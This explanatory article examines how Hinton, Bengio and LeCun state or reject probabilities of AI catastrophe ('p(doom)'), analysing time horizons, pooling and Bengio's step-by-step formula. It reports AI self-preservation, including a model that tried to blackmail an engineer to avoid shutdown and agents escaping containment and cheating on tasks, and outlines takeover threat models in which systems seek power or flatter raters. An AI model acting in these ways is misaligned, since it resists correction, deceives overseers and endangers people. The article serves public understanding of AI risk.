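# Why Leading AI Scientists Disagree About Stating a Probability of AI Catastrophe

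## Who are the researchers in this dispute, and what would a probability of AI catastrophe mean?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists whose work on neural networks underlies almost all of today's AI. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between the units. Researchers call this method deep learning when the network has many layers. In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave the three men the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for breakthroughs that "have made deep neural networks a critical component of computing" (ACM, 2019).

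Since 2023 the researchers have disagreed publicly about whether AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and about whether anyone should put a percentage on that outcome. Hinton and Bengio have given percentages, while LeCun dismisses both the percentages and the danger.

### The three laureates

Hinton began graduate work at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, when building AI from neural networks was in disrepute, according to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM. In 1986 he published, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, the paper that popularised backpropagation, a way to work out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjust that connection accordingly. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest with a network called AlexNet, and much of the field turned to deep learning afterwards.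 He worked at Google from 2013 until May 2023, when he resigned to speak freely about the risks of AI. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. He is now a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto.

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award. *Hinton, LeCun & Bengio Named 2018 ACM Turing Award Laureates* (Wan, 2019) lists the work he won it for: probabilistic models of sequences, representations of words as strings of numbers, the "attention" mechanism that lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter, and generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another is trained to detect it. He is the most cited living scientist, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.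 In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with $40 million from philanthropists. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes it as an attempt to build an alternative to the big companies' models.

LeCun invented convolutional neural networks, which transformed computer vision. He did his postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, as GeekWire noted when the three won the award. He has taught at New York University since 2003. He joined Meta in 2013, became its chief AI scientist, and left at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a Paris-based company where he is executive chairman. The company aims to build what he calls "world models", which Fortune (2025) describes as systems that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan complex actions, rather than only predicting the next word as a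 language model does.

Nobody can dismiss any of the three researchers as an outsider. They learned the subject partly from one another, but they draw opposite conclusions about where it leads.

### The catastrophe they argue about

*Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 Axios explainer, describes two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts. People might use a very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to make a biological agent or to attack infrastructure on a scale no human team could manage. Or people might lose control of the AI.

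Loss of control needs more explanation than misuse, because no company sets out to build a machine that would seize power. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains how it could happen anyway. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing. They then train it by trial and error, adjusting the network so that behaviour that earns a good score becomes more likely. The finished system still behaves as if it were collecting those scores, working out the effects of its possible actions and selecting the ones that lead to its goals.

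Those goals are often vague. Some of the training rewards whatever human raters approve of, and a system can win their approval by flattering them or hiding things. Almost any goal is also easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has more control over its surroundings. Researchers call staying on and gaining control instrumental goals because they help a system reach its other goals. A system can therefore come to resist replacement even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Bengio adds that "seek" and "try" are shorthand here, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight, and that the argument does not require the machine to have feelings or experiences.

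A more capable AI system is better at finding actions that achieve its goals, including goals that people never intended. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If a superintelligent system pursued the wrong goal, people might be unable to stop it. The result would be an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies.

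The laureates disagree about how far this reasoning applies. Bengio wrote his account after a summer in which AI agents had escaped containment and cheated on their tasks, and he expects such behaviour to grow more severe unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. But the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios also cites, concludes that current systems cannot cause a loss of human control. The dispute is mainly about future systems, which is why it quickly becomes a dispute about probabilities.

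### p(doom)

People in the field call the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe "p(doom)", after the mathematical notation for the probability of an event. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the expression "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to reasoning and, increasingly, to the dangers of AI. He used it to mean the probability that the world would end from any cause, and asked why people kept overestimating it. One of his guesses was that predicting doom attracts attention. His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had put the probability at one half in a book and received attention for it.

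For more than a decade the expression stayed mostly within that community and among AI researchers. It came into general use in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public. By the end of that year, newspapers and business magazines were explaining it to readers.

A p(doom) is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. By contrast, a motor insurer who puts the chance of a claim at 5% can base that figure on the frequency of claims among thousands of past drivers. As the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has happened in 20% of comparable cases. No such cases exist, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, adds that there is no standard method of calculation, so each figure reflects one person's judgment of how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to make it do what its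 makers intend, and how well governments will cope.

A credence still has a definite meaning. The textbook way to define one is with a bet. Someone whose credence in an event is 20% should be willing to pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event occurs. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect, but a comparison does. Suppose humanity's fate could be decided by spinning a wheel with a known share of losing slots, instead of by how the future actually unfolds. Someone has a p(doom) of 20% if they would spin the wheel when fewer than 20% of the slots lose and would decline when more than 20% do.

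### What a number has to fix

Published figures run from effectively zero, for LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts to find out why they differ so widely. Part of the gap is real disagreement about AI, and part arises because people use the same term to answer different questions. Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* advises caution in comparing the figures directly for that second reason.

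Before anyone can compare two probabilities, each speaker has to fix four things:

- the event (extinction, takeover or collapse);
- the time horizon, meaning the period within which the event must happen;
- the conditions under which the probability holds;
- whether the number is the speaker's own view or one adjusted for what other people think.

A person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe can more than double depending on which event counts as one. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. He gave about the same figure for AI killing most or all people, and roughly 50% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. Any of these could be called his p(doom), but *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists only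 the figure of about 50% for him among experts' guesses.

Time horizons vary even more. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) found people using "p(doom)" for the probability of death by AI within 5 to 10 years and within 80 to 200, and noted that the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently means at any time. If the risk were a steady 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe would be just under 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century. A forecast can state both the event and the date. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI responsible for about three of the five percentage points.

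It is easier to miss that a probability is conditional, meaning that it applies only if something else happens first. For AI, that condition is usually that superintelligence is built. Someone who sees a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a 20% chance that it ends in catastrophe if it does, can truthfully say either "20%" or "10%" (half of 20%, ignoring other routes to catastrophe). Growiec and Prettner split p(doom) into a chain of four conditional probabilities, which at least shows readers where two experts disagree.

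The probability also depends on what people do about the danger, which speakers seldom mention. The philosopher Toby Ord's well-known estimate of 10% for this century already allows for serious efforts to reduce the risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that the figure would probably be far higher without them. A reader who takes Ord's 10% as the risk without such efforts misreads his estimate and probably underestimates the danger. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* similarly complained that a bare number sounds like a constant of nature, when the real probability could rise or fall a great deal with human behaviour.

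A person giving a probability may report what their own reasoning suggests, or may first move towards the opinions of other informed people, which is called pooling. Hinton's figure is above 50% before pooling and 10 to 20% after it, so lists that give different figures for him can both be accurate. An average that mixes the two kinds of figure can count some people's opinions twice. Suppose one expert independently thinks 50% and another 2%, and the first, out of respect for the second, announces the midpoint, 26%. A journalist who averages the two announced figures gets 14%, though the average of the experts' independent estimates is 26%.

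Two people can give the same probability of AI catastrophe and hold very different views. Suppose an engineer says, "There's a 10% chance that AI will have killed everyone by 2036," and an economist says, "If superintelligence is ever built, there's a 10% chance that people lose control to it for good." A newspaper could print both as "p(doom): 10%". But suppose the engineer thinks superintelligence has a one-in-nine chance of arriving by 2036 and would then have a 90% chance of killing everyone, which multiplies out to 10%. The engineer would then put the chance of losing control, if superintelligence is built, at 90% or more. The economist expects superintelligence late in the century, if at all, and expects humans to survive even if they lose control of it, so the economist would put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 close to zero. They disagree about when superintelligence will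 come, how likely it is to go wrong, and what happens to people if it does.

People who expect the same outcome can also give very different probabilities. A commenter on King's essay imagined two people who both think it very likely that AI will take control away from humans without killing them. One counts that as doom and says 90%, while the other counts only extinction, says 5%, and considers AI worth the risk. They leave the conversation believing that they disagree about what will happen, when they actually disagree about whether to accept it.

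### Numbers, warnings and denials

Someone asked about AI catastrophe can give a probability, warn of the danger without giving one, or deny that there is much danger. In public debate, people often assume that anyone who declines to give a number thinks the risk is small.

Bengio's recent statements show that a researcher can give a grave warning without stating a probability. In September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI and needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms, in an interview carried as BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). He had given a figure of 20% three years earlier, so the choice need not be permanent. King, who worries about the risk himself, recommends on tactical grounds that researchers tell general audiences AI is risky and leave out percentages, because explicit probabilities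 strike most people as odd and make the claim easier to dismiss.

LeCun denies that human extinction from AI is a concern, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Compilers of p(doom) lists often enter him at 0%, treating his refusal to take the exercise seriously as an estimate.

Researchers can agree that these probabilities are guesses and still disagree about the danger. In remarks that Axios collected, Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates them is "really just making a wild guess", and LeCun also called any guess a wild one. Hinton nevertheless puts the probability at 10 to 20%. LeCun judges doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is also a claim about probability, though without a figure.

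## What numbers has Geoffrey Hinton given, and how did he reach them?

Hinton usually puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20%. He has said that his own estimate is above 50%, but that he lowers it to that range because other people he knows think the danger is smaller. He offers no calculation for his own estimate, and he calls all such numbers guesses or gut feelings. The event and time period his estimates cover change from one interview to the next, partly because the interviewer often supplies them.

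| Date and place | Figure | Event | Period | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | None: "not inconceivable" | AI wipes out humanity | None | Declined to say more |
| Later in 2023 | About 10% | AI destroys humanity | None | |
| June 2024, METR | Above 50% (own view); 10–20% (after pooling) | Existential catastrophe | None | "A good chance of surviving it" |
| December 2024, BBC Radio 4 | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years | |
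| April 2025, CBS | 10–20% | AI takeover | None | "Wild guess" |
| July 2025, AI for Good | About 20% | AI "devours all of us" | 20 years | "Gut feelings" |
| September 2026, BBC Newsnight | About 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Nobody knows how to estimate it |
| October 2026, The Guardian | 10–20% | Extinction | Coming decades | Not meant as a prediction |
| October 2026, El País | 1%, in the headline | AI "will destroy us" | None | |
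| November 2026, Channel 4 News | "A significant chance" | AI exterminates mankind | None | People could still prevent it |

### From no number to 10%

In March 2023 Hinton took the danger seriously but would not put a figure on it. When a CBS interviewer asked whether they could put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, according to the transcript *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*. He then said it was "not inconceivable" and that he would leave it there. He added that he was worried because a good outcome needed everybody to be sensible.

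Hinton used to think that AI with general human abilities was 30 to 50 years away or more, but by spring 2023 he thought it might be less than 20. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, in remarks that Fortune (2023) carried in May. His alarm therefore began with a revised timetable, and he had not measured the danger itself in any new way.

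Hinton announced his departure from Google in The New York Times on 1 May 2023. He told Zhao (2025) that he was leaving anyway, because he was 75 and had always planned to retire at that age. He did choose the timing so that he could speak freely to the newspaper and warn about superintelligent AI taking control. He gave up less by leaving than people imply when they call it a resignation in protest, so his departure is weaker evidence of how worried he was. But it did free him to talk about AI without considering the effect on Google.

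Hinton gave his first percentage later that year. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at about 10%, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang"). He didn't specify a time period, so the estimate can't be compared exactly with the later figures.

### The private figure and the public one

Hinton gave the fullest account of his number in June 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said he thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was less. He considered 10 to 20% a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

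*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, quotes Hinton as thinking the risk "is more than 50 percent." The quotation is genuine and reports what he concludes from his own reasoning, but the page omits that he doesn't present this figure as the best available estimate.

Hinton can reasonably lower his estimate when capable colleagues have seen roughly the same evidence and are less worried, because he may have made a mistake. But their opinions deserve that weight only if they have thought about the question as hard as he has and have not simply deferred to each other.

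He did not say how he combined the opinions. The sums below are illustrations and not his method. Suppose his own view is exactly 50% and everyone else's is 5%. One way to combine them is a weighted average. If *w* is the share of the weight that he gives to his own view, then

pooled probability = 50% × *w* + 5% × (1 − *w*).

This comes to 10% when *w* is 11%, and to 20% when *w* is 33%. Hinton would be treating himself as one of nine equally reliable people to reach 10%, and as one of three to reach 20%.

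Another common rule averages the logarithms of the odds. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Averaging their logarithms with equal weight is the same as multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, which gives 0.23 to 1, or about 19%. An ordinary average with equal weights gives 27.5%. So under the log-odds rule, Hinton could give his own opinion as much weight as everyone else's combined and still get a figure within his published range.

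Hinton's 10 to 20% therefore fits either giving his own judgment almost no weight or giving it half the weight. "Everybody I know" must surely mean more than nine people. If he counted each person equally and the rest averaged 5%, his own view would hardly move the result, and his figure would be much closer to 5%. The people he knows may be more worried than that, or he may give his own view more weight than each of theirs, but he probably did no arithmetic at all.

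### The same range for different events

On BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme in December 2024, Hinton gave a "10% to 20%" chance of human extinction within three decades. The Guardian's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) treated this as an increase, and he did say the technology was advancing "much faster" than expected. But he had given METR the same range six months earlier, and his 10% from 2023 had no date attached, so it is hard to tell whether his view of the overall risk had changed. It is also not entirely clear what the percentages refer to. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the "godfather" of AI* (2024), an account of the same interview, attaches them to "catastrophic consequences for humanity", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

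In April 2025, Hinton told CBS that the probability of AI becoming much smarter than people and taking control is "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", a range he thought nearly all experts could accept. His own estimate was again 10 to 20%, which he called a "wild guess", and he regretted that it put him in agreement with Elon Musk. Nolan's Fortune article, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, includes the "wild guess" caveat. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* omits it and gives 10 to 20% as his estimate of the chance that AI will "eventually" take control.

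Extinction and takeover should not normally get the same probability, since an AI system could take over and leave people alive. If Hinton gives both 10 to 20%, either he thinks a takeover would nearly always kill everyone, or he is using one rough number for several kinds of disaster. The second explanation seems more likely, since he claims little precision.

The best record of how Hinton reaches such a figure is his interview at the AI for Good summit in July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, said that Hinton's public comments seemed to put the chance of "something catastrophic" befalling humanity within 20 years at about 20%, and asked whether that was correct. "More or less, yes," Hinton replied, adding that "these numbers are all just gut feelings" and that there was no really good way to estimate them. The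 two then joked about a tiger cub that grows up and eats its owner, and agreed that they meant a 20% chance that it would devour everybody, rather than a certainty that it would devour a fifth of the audience.

Thompson had proposed the probability, the event and the period, and Hinton had agreed. Within a minute, the event had changed from "something catastrophic" to the death of everyone, but the probability was still 20%. Hinton's answer may still have been sincere, but this exchange is a reason not to read the difference between "20% in 20 years" and "10 to 20% in 30 years" as the result of seven months of further thought.

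### From Newsnight to the 1% headline

Hinton did not become more confident in the numbers as the danger began to seem closer. In August 2026 he told CNN that anybody estimating the probability was making a wild guess, in remarks that Axios later collected. Soon afterward Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. When Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* just after that, on 9 September, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked him whether he agreed.

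"A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," Geoffrey Hinton said. "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) prints both sentences but also reports that he endorsed a probability of "over 10%", slightly more than he said. He accepted the low end of another researcher's figure as reasonable, which is a weaker commitment than producing his own.

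Hinton was firmer in rejecting a very low number. He said it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%, according to *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Business Insider report. He also said that he once thought 30 to 50 years were left, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

In October, Hinton told The Guardian that the chance of extinction over the next few decades was 10 to 20%, DoNews reports. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had attacked his predictions the month before, and Hinton answered with an analogy about boarding a vehicle that has a 10% chance of crashing. He also said that he wasn't predicting anything. He gave a number to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He therefore seems to have meant the figure as a rough indication of the danger, with little importance attached to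 the difference between 10% and 20%.

On 21 October, the headline of El País' *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that he is not a doomer and "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". This seems to contradict everything else, but the Spanish version, El País' *Geoffrey Hinton, el padrino de la IA* (2026), also has 1%, so the figure is not a typing error in one edition.

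If the 1% is his new estimate, he cut his figure by a factor of ten in six weeks, to the number he had called foolish on *Newsnight*. The Guardian had published his 10 to 20% only eight days before. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in the same month he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. His signature proves little about his estimate, because someone who saw a 1% chance of extinction might well sign too.

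Other explanations fit his record better. He may have offered 1% as a minimum, saying something like "even if it's only 1%", as he did on CBS in 2025. He may have meant a shorter period. A 1% risk each year adds up to just under 10% over a decade, which would almost exactly match his *Newsnight* figure. Or the newspaper may have got the number wrong. The headline gives no period or caveat, so it doesn't show which explanation is right, and it is poor evidence that Hinton changed his mind. Any list that gives 1% as his current p(doom) should also include the other October figure.

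Hinton gave no percentage in his latest statement. In November, Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News asked him whether there was really a chance that AI could rise up and exterminate mankind. He answered, "I think there is a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). He also said that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not putting nearly enough effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI.

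### What a shorter period does to the number

Hinton repeatedly gave figures at or near 10% from 2023 to 2026, but these are directly comparable only if they cover the same length of time. A 10% risk within ten years is a much graver forecast than a 10% risk within thirty. For illustration, if the risk were a constant 10% per decade, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for three decades would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so the risk over 30 years would be about 27%.

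Hinton's figures cover different periods, but they can be compared as risks per decade if the rate is assumed to be constant. The 10 to 20% over 30 years that he gave on Radio 4 is then between 3.5 and 7% per decade, the 20% over 20 years from AI for Good is just under 11%, and the *Newsnight* figure is 10%. On this reading, his estimate for the coming decade rose by at least two fifths between December 2024 and September 2026, and perhaps nearly tripled, while the headline number stayed about the same or fell.

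But a constant rate, which would make AI equally likely to kill everyone in each decade, is a poor model of what Hinton believes. He thinks the danger begins when machines become smarter than people, and his statements have changed most on how soon that will happen. In April 2025 he said that AI with human-like abilities could arrive in ten years or less, and three months later he worried that the futurist Ray Kurzweil might be right to expect superintelligence by 2029.

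Suppose someone believes throughout that superintelligence, once built, has a 20% chance of killing everyone. If they raise their estimate of the chance that it arrives in the next ten years from 15% to 50%, their estimate of the risk for the decade rises from 3% to 10%, although they have not become more pessimistic about superintelligence itself. Hinton's shift between 2024 and 2026 looks much like this. His *Newsnight* answer and the 10 to 20% over several decades that he gave The Guardian a month later can also both be true if much of the danger falls in the first ten years.

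### Do his reasons support 10 to 20%?

Hinton's most general reason is that people have no experience of managing anything smarter than themselves. He told the *Today* programme that humans would be like three-year-olds compared with future AI. There are very few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and the one he usually gives is a baby controlling its mother.

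Read as a statistical argument, this supports a number well above 20%, which is closer to Hinton's private figure than to his public one. If the less intelligent party almost never stays in control, people would almost certainly lose control of superintelligence once they built it. But the comparison is weakened by the fact that people, unlike chickens, design the more intelligent party. They build AI systems, choose what to train them on, and can test them before release. Hinton's own proposals depend on that difference, since he wants international institutes to work out how to train AI to be benevolent.

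His other main argument, which Bengio also makes, is about instrumental goals, which Hinton calls subgoals. At AI for Good, he gave the example that anyone who wants to get from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Gaining power and staying switched on are likewise steps toward other goals. Hinton said the system would work out that it needed to preserve itself, rather than have this as an instinct. As an early case, he cited a language model that, without being trained to, tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to shut it down.

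The blackmail case is evidence that a current model can behave as the argument describes. But one case is not enough to establish how often such behaviour will survive better training, or whether an attempt would succeed.

In a later interview with The Atlantic, summarised in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton imagined an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Greater intelligence would therefore prevent that mistake, but Hinton thinks the danger would remain, because understanding what people meant is different from caring about it, and the "main concern" of today's systems is whatever goal someone gives them. He thinks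 even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control, because that is how to get things done.

He is also unconvinced by evidence that current models have firm limits. Thompson asked him about an Apple paper in which reasoning models failed once the puzzles became hard enough. Hinton replied that people also give up on very hard problems, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. He thinks digital minds have an advantage over people because many copies of one network can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned. Even without robots or an army, a system could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", he said on *Newsnight*, or carry out devastating cyberattacks.

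These are reasons to take the danger seriously, but they don't lead to any particular percentage. Two people could accept every argument in the last few paragraphs and still reach very different numbers. One might think there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within 20 years, a 30% chance that it would then try to take control, and a 30% chance that people would fail to stop it. Multiplied together, these come to 4.5%. The other might put the same three steps at 90%, 80% and 80%, and get 58%. Hinton's arguments show that each step could happen, but getting a number also requires judging how likely each step is, and he calls that judgment a gut feeling.

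Hinton also rarely says whether his 10 to 20% assumes that people take his advice, that they continue on the present course, or some average of the two. He told CBS that AI companies should spend something like a third of their computing power on safety research, and he has said that a takeover becomes more likely if the world carries on with a profit-driven approach. So the probability must be lower if people take his advice.

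### The radiologists

Hinton has a forecasting record, and the best-known prediction in it was wrong. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, within five years. Hospitals still employ them ten years later. Critics often bring this up, and fairly, because he was an authority on the technology and made a confident public claim with a date.

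When Thompson raised the prediction in 2025, Hinton said he had been off "by about a factor of three", though he added that he didn't mean exactly three. He blamed the error partly on underestimating how conservative the medical professions are. By this account, he had the direction right but misjudged the speed. That is convenient for him, because tripling the original five years moves the deadline to about 2031, and the prediction can't be proved wrong before then.

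The explanation is still plausible. If he tends to expect things too early by a factor of three, his 10% within ten years might really be 10% within thirty, or about 3.5% for the coming decade at a constant rate. How far this correction applies to loss of control depends on what slowed radiology down. Hospitals have regulators, insurers and cautious staff, who can delay the adoption of AI. Similar friction would delay loss of control if that requires institutions to hand AI systems real authority, but not if it could begin inside an AI company, with a system that its developers are still testing.

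He has also been wrong in the opposite direction. He long expected human-level AI to take 30 to 50 years or more, then sharply shortened that estimate, and in 2025 he said that AI had developed even faster than he had expected. He therefore overestimated how fast a profession would adopt the technology and underestimated how fast the technology would improve. Both kinds of error matter for a probability of catastrophe, and two examples are far too few to work out how to correct his estimate.

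None of Hinton's catastrophe figures can be checked yet, and nobody could check the extinction figures after an extinction. In November 2026 he gave a warning that can be checked sooner. Booth (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*, reported his view that AI could trigger a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. He gave no probability, so he will not strictly have been wrong if 2027 ends without such an incident.

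## How has Yoshua Bengio used probabilities, in interviews and in scientific reports?

In 2023, Bengio put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 20%. He built this figure from the probabilities of separate steps, having already published a formula for combining them, whereas Hinton calls his own figure a gut feeling. Bengio does not seem to have withdrawn the estimate since, or to have repeated it much. He now argues that the exact figure hardly matters, because even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. The joint statements and reports that he signs or leads describe the danger in words rather than probabilities.

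### The 20% estimate

In July 2023, Bengio told Australia's ABC News that he "got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic," as quoted on If Anyone Builds It. For weeks he had been asking people to convince him that he shouldn't worry, and nobody had. ABC reported two of the estimates behind that figure, a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI systems or people would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale.

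Three weeks before that article, he had published a method that fits these inputs. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggested that people stop trying to predict catastrophe directly and ask about better-defined events that could lead to it. He wrote a poll with four statements, each of which assumes that society makes no relevant change to its structure or regulations:

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
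- **B:** If A is true, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** If A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **D:** If A happens and then B or C does, existing defences will protect people from catastrophe.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

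P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

The middle bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming neither affects the other. Suppose someone answers 50% for A, 30% for B, 30% for C and 20% for D. The middle bracket is then 51%, and the whole product is 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.8, or about 20%.

Those answers would match everything ABC reported, but that doesn't prove Bengio used them. ABC referred to human-level AI and the poll to superhuman AI, and other answers also give 20%. If his chance of B or C was 80%, for instance, he must have thought that existing defences had an even chance of holding.

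If the 20% did come from this formula, it isn't what most lists of p(doom) suggest. It is the risk if governments do nothing new, so it would overstate Bengio's view of the risk if he expected them to act. It leaves out superhuman AI that arrives after the first ten years, as well as systems that fall short of superhuman ability, which he thinks could also be dangerous. It also covers more than extinction, because in the same post he counts as catastrophic both the death of a large fraction of humanity and severe damage to human rights and democracy. *If Anyone Builds It* nevertheless includes his 20% in a list of probabilities for "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes".

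Bengio's estimate would have roughly doubled if the question had covered two decades instead of one, even with the same beliefs about the danger. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, he had expected superhuman AI to take 20 to 100 years to arrive, but by the time he gave this estimate, his 95% confidence interval was 5 to 20 years. If the remaining 5% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, he saw only a 2.5% chance that it would take more than 20 years. Replacing the 50% for A with 97.5% (and ignoring the condition about cost) raises the result from 20% to about 40%.

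Bengio also explained that he would combine several experts' answers by multiplying each expert's factors together and then averaging the products. Suppose half the experts put each of the three factors at 90% and the other half put each at 10%. Their products are 72.9% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%. Averaging each factor first would make all three 50%, for a product of 12.5%. Averaging first gives too low a number because experts who rate one factor as likely also tend to rate the others as likely.

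Bengio also meant the formula to show where policy could help. He wrote that restricting access to superhuman AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. This holds if each user has a small and independent chance of causing a disaster. If there is a 50% chance that at least one of a million users causes a disaster, the chance with a thousand users is about 0.07%. But he also worries that a system could develop a goal of self-preservation on its own. Every copy might share that flaw, in which case limiting access to a thousand careful users would be much less safe than the calculation implies.

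Bengio's estimate is better documented than Hinton's, so a critic can see which step to dispute. Each input is still a judgment, which Bengio supported with arguments rather than data. He treated these judgments as provisional and asked readers to retake the poll after reading his arguments to see whether their answers had changed.

### From 20% to "even 1%"

Bengio often warned about AI without giving a figure, even in 2023. In a WNYC Studios interview about an open letter calling for a halt to work on the most powerful systems, he said there was a "non-negligible risk" that AI could disrupt democracies in the short term. He said loss of control might follow in the coming years, with potentially worse results.

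In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio asked how "generally rational colleagues" with the same humanist values could disagree so strongly about existential risk, and called for more humility. A year after the FAQ, and after numerous debates, many of them with his friend LeCun, he returned to the arguments against his position in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

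In October 2025 he mentioned a much smaller number, telling The Wall Street Journal that extinction, and lesser catastrophes such as the destruction of democracies, are so bad that "even if there was only a 1% chance" of one, it would not be acceptable (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). He expected major risks from AI models in five to ten years, but thought people should prepare in case they came sooner.

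Bengio was describing how little risk would be enough to justify action, not lowering his estimate from 20% to 1%. Someone who believes the risk is 20% can say the same thing. The remark comes from an October 2025 interview, but Fortune ran the story again in May 2026. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* then reported that he had "renewed" his warning, although it did give the interview's original date.

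The percentage he uses for this purpose may also vary. A summary of another interview, on the site Podcasts Distilled, gives the unacceptable level as 0.1%. The summary may not use his exact words, but a tenfold difference would matter little to his argument because he thinks the actual risk is well above either level.

Bengio's tone changed during 2026, but he gave no new probability. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that he had become strikingly more optimistic, as he gathered a board of advisers for LawZero and saw a possible technical fix. By September he was telling AFP that people were losing control of AI. He said that if AI no longer needed humans to act in the physical world, "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity", according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). He stressed that this was an extreme, and that an AI shutting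 down a banking system would already be very serious. In November he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

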